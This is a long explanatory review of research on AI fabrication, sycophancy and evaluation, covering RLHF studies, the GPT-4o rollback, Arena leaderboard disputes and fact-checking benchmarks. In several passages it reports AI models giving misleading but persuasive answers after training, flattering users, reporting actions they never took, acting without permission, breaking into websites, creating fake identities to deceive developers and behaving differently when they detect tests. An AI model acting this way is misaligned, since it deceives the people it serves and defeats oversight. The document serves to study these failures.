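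Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed tests resemble everyday use less than ordinary tests do, since users rarely say how much an error would harm them. Sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained also leaves no category for hedged answers such as "I would guess". It works poorly for long answers, because a biography with one wrong date counts as wrong, just like one that is false throughout.

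The theory does not account for how convincing an error is, which is its most important gap in explaining why people miss fabrications. It treats all the falsehoods in question as plausible and estimates how often a model will produce them. A model that named a random date in five words would fit the theory as well as one that invented a parish register to support the date.

### Calibration before and after post-training

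If post-training makes a model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy, its errors will be harder to recognise. The best-known evidence that this happens is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. The charts compare the probability the model gave each option in multiple-choice questions with how often that option was right. The probabilities matched these frequencies well after pretraining, but much less well after reinforcement learning.

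Rewarding correct answers can make a model overconfident even without human approval. Suppose a pretrained model gives answer A a 60% chance and answer B a 40% chance, and these probabilities are accurate. If the model picks A and B in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always picks A, it will be right 60% of the time. A reward for right answers will therefore push the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Either a human or an automatic grader could have this effect, so the GPT-4 charts don't show which kind of reward made calibration worse.

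Some loss of calibration is desirable. In the proof about pretraining, a well-calibrated model imitates its training text closely, so it has to name dates it has no grounds for. A model that says "I don't know" instead imitates the text less closely, so it can be miscalibrated in that sense while making fewer false statements. The GPT-4 charts are more worrying because the model's probabilities became less accurate on questions that had no option to abstain, and it didn't avoid any errors as a result.

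More recent results show that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 were overconfident on SimpleQA, but the tests covered only the finished models, so we can't tell how much of the overconfidence came from post-training. Post-training doesn't seem to destroy all the useful information, since the finished models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had internal probabilities that still separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

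Post-training can also make models abstain more. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* reports that o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests they may use their reasoning to recognise when they don't know something. But o4-mini, a later reasoning model, answered almost everything, so reasoning doesn't guarantee abstention.

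### Truthfulness after training on preferences

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) measured truthfulness at each stage of preference training in four small models with 1.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The preferences came from about 100,000 examples in a public Anthropic dataset, each pairing an answer people had chosen with one they had rejected.

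The models first learned to imitate the chosen answers through supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then trained them further with either PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that uses a reward model, or DPO, which trains directly on the pairs of answers. They tested the models on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, with four or five options per question.

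Accuracy fell for every model, by 25% on average. The 25% seems to be relative to the starting level, since a chart caption calls the decrease slight. For example, a model that started at 28% would drop to 21%. Guessing at random among four or five options would give 20% to 25%, so a drop of that size near the bottom of the scale may be weak evidence of how much the models knew.

Most of the decline came from supervised fine-tuning, before the models were optimized for reward, so the result is weak evidence that training on approval makes models less truthful. Human preferences may still have contributed, since people chose the answers that the models imitated. The models also became much more likely to agree with stereotypes, and Li and colleagues suspect that the training taught them to agree with users in general.

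Preference training also improved some results. The models missed 57% of morally wrong actions before it and about 40% after. Kalai and colleagues also cite work in which RLHF reduced false statements, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Li and colleagues expect larger models to follow the same trend, but they didn't test any. Because the models only had to pick an option, the study can't show whether their errors became more persuasive.

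### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion directly. They had people judge answers that two models, each with about 7 billion parameters, gave before and after reinforcement learning.

The first model, based on Llama 2, answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset. It chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The second, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark. Both tasks had known solutions, so the researchers could check whether people approved an answer because it was right.

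They trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest official tests. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

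The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to judge each answer and could look at the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens long. The ten programming evaluators were students who had used Python. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and none of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after the training.

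The table shows how the evaluators' judgments changed. The evaluator false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that they accepted as correct.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluator false positive rate | Judgments that were mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
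| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before training, so the extra approval didn't reflect better work. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the questions can't explain the rise. Each rate seems to be based on only about 100 wrong answers, which would give the 23.5-point rise a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin is large but doesn't put the increase itself in doubt.

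Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the results. Reduced effort doesn't explain them either, because the evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

Fabrication helped make the wrong answers convincing. In one example, the question was what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model chose the wrong answer both before and after training. Before training, it argued in general terms that publishers would have more money to invest. Afterwards, it produced what looked like quotations from the passage, with named researchers and precise figures for how much the British and American economies would benefit. The evaluator accepted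 this answer because of the "statement and statistics".

The model also fabricated evidence before training, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense, and its arguments sometimes defended one answer and then the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the false evidence supported the chosen answer.

Similarly, wrong programs written before training usually failed the first test an evaluator tried, while those written afterwards could pass every test the evaluator tried. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests, while the earlier program, which evaluators had rejected, passed 58%. The later programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests.

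As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading task, evaluators often found these models' explanations unconvincing and said they were unsure. This suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the errors persuasive.

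### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the training setup may explain much of the result. While rerunning the experiment's code to build on it, they found that the trained model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, either A or B. Even before reinforcement learning, it had answered B 88.5% of the time.

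The code cut the passages to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of their average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened ones still contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o answered no for 86% to 88% of the examples. The model usually couldn't work out the right answer, and it was right about 50% of the time, no better than chance.

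The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones and could only reward arguments that sounded good.

The programming task had a milder version of the same problem. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read code.

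They then repeated the training for one of the three setups, the reading task with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it chose an answer. This time, training raised both the reward and accuracy. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although the figures in an appendix are 36% and 70%.

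To find out how much the passages mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but shortened its passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They define reward hacking (earning a higher reward without doing the task better) as accuracy falling while the reward rises, and that didn't happen here. They conclude that the original result is fragile.

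Wen and colleagues' main finding was that approval rose while correctness barely changed. It didn't depend on correctness falling, so this last test weakens it less than it seems to. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may well be learning to argue more persuasively. Only human evaluators could show whether it is, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation.

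They acknowledge this and other limits. They didn't rerun the programming task or the reading task with the other reward model, and they didn't test the effects of the newer model and the added reasoning separately. Each run needed eight specialised processors for about three days, which strained an academic budget. They accept that training on human feedback can in principle reward misleading people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how often or how strongly it happens in ordinary RLHF.

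The original researchers have replied in writing that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading developers may have to do the same. They deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They still describe the effect as unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

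Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. That is slightly too strong, because an appendix lists the inputs to each stage of training for the reading task, and the passage isn't among them. But the main text presents the setup as standard practice and doesn't explain that the reward model couldn't check the answers, so few readers would have realised it.

### What survives the criticism

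The criticism is about how the models were trained. It doesn't change the finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, but it's unclear which real situations that training resembles.

When a user uploads a report and asks about it, both the model and the user have the document. Training a model for that job without showing it the documents would be a mistake, and the original experiment provides little evidence about models trained properly for it. The experiment is closer to the case where someone asks a chatbot about an obscure composer and votes on the reply. The model may never have learned the answer, and the voter can't judge the reply without looking it up. A reward model trained on such votes has no more access to the facts than the voters had.

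The successful rerun fits this reading. According to the prompts that Chandna and colleagues printed, their reward model received the passage and a label showing whether each quotation matched it word for word, which made invented quotations easy to penalise. With those aids, training on a reward derived from human preferences made the model more accurate, but Chatbot Arena voters usually get no such labels.

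Accuracy also affects how many false answers people end up believing. If *a* is a model's accuracy and *f* the evaluator false positive rate, people accept

(1 − *a*) × *f*

of all answers wrongly. At 50% accuracy, the rise in *f* from 46.7% to 70.2% increases this from 23 wrong answers in every 100 to 35. At the 72% accuracy of the rerun, people would wrongly accept only about 20 in 100, even if each error were as convincing as in the original experiment. A better-informed model can mislead people less often overall while its remaining errors are harder to catch.

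The programming result is harder to dismiss, because most of the problem descriptions were complete. However, the reward came from two simple tests, not from people's approval. The result shows what can happen when a model trains against a weak check and people then rely on a similar one. The same may happen with human votes, but that is an inference.

### Which cause has better support

Guessing is the better-supported cause. The mathematics shows why pretraining produces false statements, and simple arithmetic shows that ordinary grading rewards guesses. In tests, four leading models guessed, and their accuracy fell when they were stopped from guessing. It is uncertain how much benchmark scores influence what developers do.

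The claim that training on approval makes errors more convincing depends heavily on one study of small models, and that study's setup is disputed. There is also some indirect support. Raters give assertive answers higher scores and miss more of the errors in them, and a reward model trained on those scores could learn the same preference. Training on such a reward probably affects how convincing errors are, but nobody can reliably estimate the size of the effect in current models.

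The two causes can also affect the same answer. In the reading experiment, the model had to choose A or B, usually without the information it needed, so it had to guess. The reward then shaped its argument for the guess. If the model had been able to abstain, penalising errors might have led it to do so, but it wouldn't necessarily have made the remaining wrong answers easier to spot.

A better experiment would train four versions of one model, giving the full passage to the model, the reward model, both or neither, and then have people judge the answers under a time limit. If false positives rose mainly when the reward model lacked the passage, that would confirm that approval from graders who can't check the answers makes errors more convincing. If they rose only when the model itself lacked the passage, the main problem would be the model's lack of information, and giving it better information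 would help more than changing the graders.

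## The GPT-4o update that passed its user tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. It had relied on users' approval both to train the update and to decide whether to release it, and users in a small trial liked the update. OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29), is short and blames too much focus on "short-term feedback". It doesn't mention the trial or any doubts among OpenAI's own testers. Simon Willison described it as "relatively thin" in a blog post with the same title. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch. Neither account reports how many people took part in the trial or how strongly they preferred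 the update.

### What changed in training

OpenAI often tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. During reinforcement learning, it uses several reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and memory, the feature that carries information about a user between conversations. The buttons are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

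A simplified example shows how changes that look harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If user feedback has a weight of *w*, the total scores are

frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*.

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once *w* is above one third. If three changes each add 0.15 to *w*, the frank answer still scores higher with any one or two of them. All three together raise *w* to 0.45, so the model learns to flatter.

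OpenAI's explanation, which it calls an early assessment, is similar but less precise. The company doesn't explain how fresher data could make a model more agreeable. It saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. The thumbs data is the most plausible cause, though neither account reports an experiment that removed only this signal.

### Why OpenAI released it

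OpenAI describes four kinds of check before a launch:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Conversations with staff who know how the model should behave | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Not reported |
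| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns from a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it, even though its staff had discussed the risk for some time. The Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, also explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI was studying emotional reliance on chatbots too, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

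According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, OpenAI had told testers to focus on tone and style. OpenAI itself writes only that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style than about sycophancy.

OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test scores and users' approval against a few testers' unfavorable impressions. It launched the update because users approved of it, and later called this "the wrong call".

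The A/B test was poor evidence on this point because it measured some of the same reactions the model had just learned to produce. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a trial, whether its answers have improved or only become more pleasing. The programmers in the experiment on misleading answers had a similar problem, because their simple tests resembled the ones used in training.

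A favourable A/B test result can be a reason for more concern. Suppose that, based on the testers' remarks, an update has a 20% chance of being sycophantic. Suppose also that sycophantic updates pass an A/B test 80% of the time and others pass 60% of the time. A pass then raises the chance that the update is sycophantic to 25%. If both kinds passed equally often, the chance would stay at 20%. In either case, users' approval gave OpenAI no reason to dismiss the testers' doubts.

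A/B tests are still useful as a condition of release, because a developer has good reason to hold back an update that users dislike. But users liking an update is a weaker reason to overrule other warnings about it, especially when the suspected fault is one that users enjoy.

### The rollback and the defence of user tests

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. The company monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the rollback was complete about five days after the release began.

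Users deserve much of the credit for the speed of the rollback, because they exposed within a weekend a problem that OpenAI's review process had failed to stop. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the rollback as a response to complaints. Willison had already heard from several journalists who wanted to write about the problem, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up.

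Part of their advantage was that there were so many of them, with about 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time. Suppose an update gives a seriously harmful answer to one user in 100,000 each week. A week-long trial with 10,000 users would have only about a 10% chance of including one such case, and the average ratings would hide it. After a full release, the update would harm about 5,000 people a week, and some of them would probably complain. But the company would learn of the problem only after people had been harmed.

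Complaints also let people describe a fault that nobody thought to ask about, which a thumbs-down button doesn't. And people can complain after weeks of use, when praise they liked at first may have become tiresome. In its first account, OpenAI admits it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The A/B test could have correctly measured what most people liked despite the complaints. If 98% of users had preferred the new version and 2% had hated it, the test result would have been favourable and ten million users would still have been unhappy. OpenAI criticised the test for lacking the right signals to detect sycophancy, not for mismeasuring users' preferences.

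Complaints probably wouldn't expose fabrication as quickly. People can recognize excessive praise just by reading it, especially in a screenshot of ChatGPT praising an obviously bad idea, but an invented date looks like a real one until someone checks it.

### How far sycophancy overlaps with fabrication

OpenAI says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Such behaviour can do serious harm without any false statement, and making up facts was not the update's main fault. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a harmful reply about an eating disorder, which Bloomberg had reported.

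The two faults overlap when the model affirms something false. If a user says that antibiotics cure flu and the model agrees, it states a falsehood as fact. If it tells a user to quit a job that night, it gives rash advice but doesn't fabricate anything. Calling a dull poem brilliant is flattery, but there is no fact to check it against. A model can also fabricate without being sycophantic, for example when the user has no opinion.

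Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* suggests a closer connection between sycophancy and confabulation. It describes sycophantic models as seeking human approval by exploiting "quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving their answers. A model could win approval in the same way by inventing an impressive detail. But even if the two behaviours share a cause, they are different, and a test for excessive praise could miss invented details.

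OpenAI doesn't report in either account how often the updated model affirmed false claims, or whether it did so more often than the previous version. The closest measurement in the studies discussed so far is from Giskard's Phare benchmark, where GPT-4o was one of the ten models that debunked significantly fewer false claims when the user sounded confident. This shows the overlap exists for GPT-4o in general, but it doesn't compare the April update with its predecessor. The finding that training models to be warm made them less reliable gives some reason to suspect that the update was less truthful, but it doesn't show by how much.

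OpenAI could distinguish sycophancy from a general loss of accuracy by giving both versions the same false claims, sometimes stated neutrally and sometimes as the user's firm belief. If the updated model agreed more often than the old one only when the user believed the claim, sycophancy would be the likely cause. If it made more errors in both conditions, it had probably become less accurate in general.

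### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let more people test models before release, and offer a choice of personalities. It also promised to train models against sycophancy and broaden its evaluations. Much of this plan would still have relied on users' approval, though OpenAI would have collected it more carefully.

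In its second account, OpenAI went further and committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was indirect or came only from testers' impressions, and even if the A/B test looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. It said it would explain the known limitations of future updates.

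The promise about hallucination matters because OpenAI had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Under that policy, an update that fabricated more than its predecessor could have launched if users liked it.

### Whether behavioural tests now block releases

The clearest evidence that models can seem trustworthy to users and still confabulate heavily is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026 but decided in September not to release. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing hard tasks without help. But it tested worse than its predecessor in two ways: it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking for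 permission.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today. That story calls the decision a delay, while Zeff writes that OpenAI scrapped the release. Both are partly right, because the journalist Jasper Jackson reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that OpenAI dropped this version but planned to build later ones on the same base model.

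This case is closer to fabrication than the GPT-4o update was, because the model reported an action it never took, much as o3 did when it told users it had run code. OpenAI calls the behaviour deception, which usually implies intent. Users face the same practical problem with or without intent, because the report sounds true and only a record of the model's actions can show that it isn't.

The decision doesn't show that a rise in factual fabrication would also stop a release. Two months earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5.5 on AA-Omniscience, a leading outside benchmark. The worse score evidently didn't prevent the launch, but this doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since Sol was also slightly more accurate and OpenAI's own tests may have given a different result.

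It is also unclear whether the GPT-4o episode led to the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had a more recent reason to be strict, because its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during the summer. Its response included pausing some training for two weeks and strengthening its "alignment training and thresholds". In the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had accessed government websites without authorization.

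OpenAI's 2025 promise was to hold back a model even when users liked it. Jain's reported remarks are about internal alignment tests, not users' opinions, so they don't show whether OpenAI had to overrule a favourable A/B test this time. By November 2026, alignment testing was a formal part of the release process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* places it at the internal deployment stage, when only the company uses a model.

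OpenAI still decides for itself which results are bad enough to stop a launch. Jackson thinks it made the right choice but objects that no government can check or overrule it. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had gone on sale earlier that month. On the day OpenAI shelved its successor, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In some simulations, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use.

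Stricter tests can also make a model less popular. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain on the trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. Users may see a model that stops to ask permission as less capable than one that carries on. According to Jackson, some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

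## Evaluations that correct votes or check claims

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that a good result in a user test would no longer outweigh warnings. Researchers have also tried to improve the tests by adjusting votes for style, asking raters better questions, or checking the model's statements. Of these methods, only checking can catch false statements that nobody notices.

### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

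LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, wanted to know why the small model GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds each answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists to the formula that turns votes into rankings. The Search Arena researchers later used the same method to study citations.

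For length, the feature is

*d* = (length<sub>A</sub> − length<sub>B</sub>) / (length<sub>A</sub> + length<sub>B</sub>),

converted to a standard scale. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 tokens counts as about the same length as one of 500, but an answer of 40 counts as much longer than one of 20.

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together. Length had a coefficient of 0.249, so between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is one unit longer on this scale wins about 56% of the votes. With length accounted for, lists, headers and bold text had coefficients of about 0.03 or less.

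Suppose model A beats model B in 56% of votes, and A's answers are usually one unit longer. The ordinary ranking puts A ahead, but style control attributes A's lead to length and ranks the models equally.

On the real leaderboard, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first.

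Style control therefore removes some of the advantage that models gain from long, well-formatted answers. Some of that advantage may be deserved, because a longer answer can be better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that shows its reasoning, and a good rebuttal of a false premise also takes more words. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on the French government-backed site Compar:IA, separates differences between models' habits from differences among one model's answers. This helps to show which features are associated with winning votes, but not whether voters are right to prefer them.

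Style control can't detect a false claim in a well-written answer. Suppose two answers have 200 words each and the same formatting, but one gives the correct year a bridge opened and the other gives a made-up year. All four style differences are zero, so the formula attributes the vote entirely to the models' strengths. If voters can't tell which year is right, the model that made one up isn't penalized. If they prefer its answer because it sounds surer, its estimated strength goes up.

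The regression could include a feature for false statements, and its coefficient would show how much voters penalize them. But someone would have to check the statements first.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 and promoted the high Chatbot Arena ranking of one of them, Maverick. The version on the leaderboard was an "experimental chat version" that differed from the released one. It ranked second, or fifth with style control, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version entered the leaderboard a few days later and ranked 32nd.

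LMArena, as the platform was then called, published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than its rivals' and often included emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". He also quotes a later interview in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could rank near the top. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

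Style control lowered the experimental version by three places, while the released version ranked 30 places below the experimental one. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so the 30-place gap may reflect a small difference in score. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the experimental version's appeal came from something other than length and formatting.

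Tone was probably part of the reason. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also corrected votes for the number of emojis and the tone of the answers, as classified by an AI model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. After this correction, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. This kind of correction works only for features that are measured, so developers can still gain votes with others.

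### *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the Arena's reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers could also raise their rankings by testing many versions of a model privately and publishing only the best score. It counts 27 private versions from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

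*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a test of how much luck could contribute to a score. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is just noise. But a developer who can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from that noise. If Meta's 27 versions had been identical, with margins of error of about 20 points each, the highest score would have been about 20 points too high on average.

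The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report a simulated effect of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replies that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimates an effect of 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. An 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead.

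New votes correct for luck but not for real differences in appeal. LMArena argues that any sizeable gain must come from a better model and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one, which assumes that voters reward what makes a model better. If a developer's 27 versions are equally truthful but some are more charming, private testing will select the most charming, and new votes will confirm the choice. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address this kind of cherry-picking.

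Singh and colleagues also trained three versions of a small model on different amounts of Arena data. As the share of that data increased from none to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena points out that an AI judge, not people, decided the ArenaHard results, but the model still became much better at producing answers the judge preferred without doing any better on the exam.

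Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score and limit developers to a few private versions, perhaps three at a time. LMArena promised a smaller change. If a developer has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the platform will mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in. Either reform would make the ranking a fairer measure of what voters like, without making voters better at noticing fabrications.

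### Better questions for raters

Petrova and colleagues recommend testing trust with specialised scenarios, such as sensitive topics or requests for high-stakes advice. These would probably reduce HUMAINE's many ties, because raters would see how each model handles such situations. Raters could judge whether a model recommends seeing a doctor, for example, but would still have trouble spotting a wrong dose, as people did in the labetalol experiment.

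Another approach is to ask about fabrication directly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* presents a questionnaire with ten statements, two for each of five qualities. Participants rate each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), and the score for a quality is

*s* = (*p* − *n*) / 4,

where *p* is the rating of the favourable statement and *n* that of the unfavourable one. Someone who agrees that the answers were factually reliable (+1) and strongly disagrees that the chatbot often made things up (−2) gives it 0.75 for factual accuracy. The scale runs from −1 to 1.

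In late 2025, 193 people each used the questionnaire to rate two of five chatbots. They asked about subjects they knew or could easily check, and also tried to trick the chatbots. One participant asked for the career of a made-up chemist, including quotations from articles criticizing his work. The average score was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for "deceptiveness", which covers whether false information was easy to recognize and whether the chatbot presented it confidently and misleadingly. In 44% of the ratings, people agreed that the chatbot had presented false information this way.

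Errors are easier to catch when people ask about things they know, which an ordinary preference test doesn't ensure. But the questionnaire still measures perceived trust. Its developers write that "a user who cannot detect an error cannot report it", and they haven't yet compared the ratings with checked facts. For example, a person who missed every fabrication can't judge the statement "False or fabricated information was easy to recognize."

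### Scoring that checks the claims

A test with known answers doesn't depend on what raters notice. The main score on AA-Omniscience, for example, penalizes the wrong guesses that voters tend to miss. But the benchmark covers only short factual questions, and a model may behave differently in a long conversation or with web search.

The benchmark's separate hallucination rate can reward too much caution, because a model that refuses every question gets a perfect 0%. This rate is useful only alongside the main score.

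Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* applies a stricter rule to longer work. It consists of 120 legal tasks developed with Harvey, a legal AI company. In a typical task, the model reads a company's contracts and writes a report on what happens to them if the company changes hands. Three AI judges grade the work, and the task's score is the share of them who find that it meets every criterion. A separate check compares the work with the source documents. If the work contains a material hallucination, meaning one that would mislead a reader on a point of substance, the task scores zero. Minor errors don't affect the score.

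The table shows some of the leading models in December 2026.

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Of these models, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets the most criteria but also has by far the most material hallucinations. A grader who checked only whether the report covered the right points would rank it first. The rule also discourages models from abstaining too much, because a model that leaves out a doubtful point will probably fail a criterion.

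Artificial Analysis added the check after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred. Expert readers may therefore penalize fabrication far more than ordinary voters do, at least in their own field.

Under the strict rule, one material hallucination reduces the score as much as ten would, and a checker's mistake can remove the credit for good work. If a checker wrongly flags 1% of true statements, about a third of flawless 40-statement reports will get at least one false flag. Artificial Analysis counts only flags that it has upheld, which should reduce this problem. It also found little sign that the judges favour models from their own developers. But all three judges are AI models and may make the same mistakes.

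The benchmark also has only 120 tasks, so Astra for Law's 20.8% has a margin of error of about seven points. Each area of law has only five tasks. Because the check relies on source documents, it would be hard to apply to everyday chats, which usually have none.

### Studies that come close to joining votes and fact-checks

When people prefer an answer that contains a fabrication, neither votes nor benchmarks can show whether they missed the fabrication or noticed it and preferred the answer anyway. To find out, researchers would have to fact-check the conversations people voted on and ask the voters which errors they had noticed. No published study seems to have done this on a large scale, but a few have come close.

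*Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the platform, reports that experts reviewed 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models, checking the facts with a search engine before choosing the better answer. The experts agreed with the users 72% to 83% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that votes aren't random. But GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the other two models, so users could often have picked the same winner as the experts without noticing any false statements.

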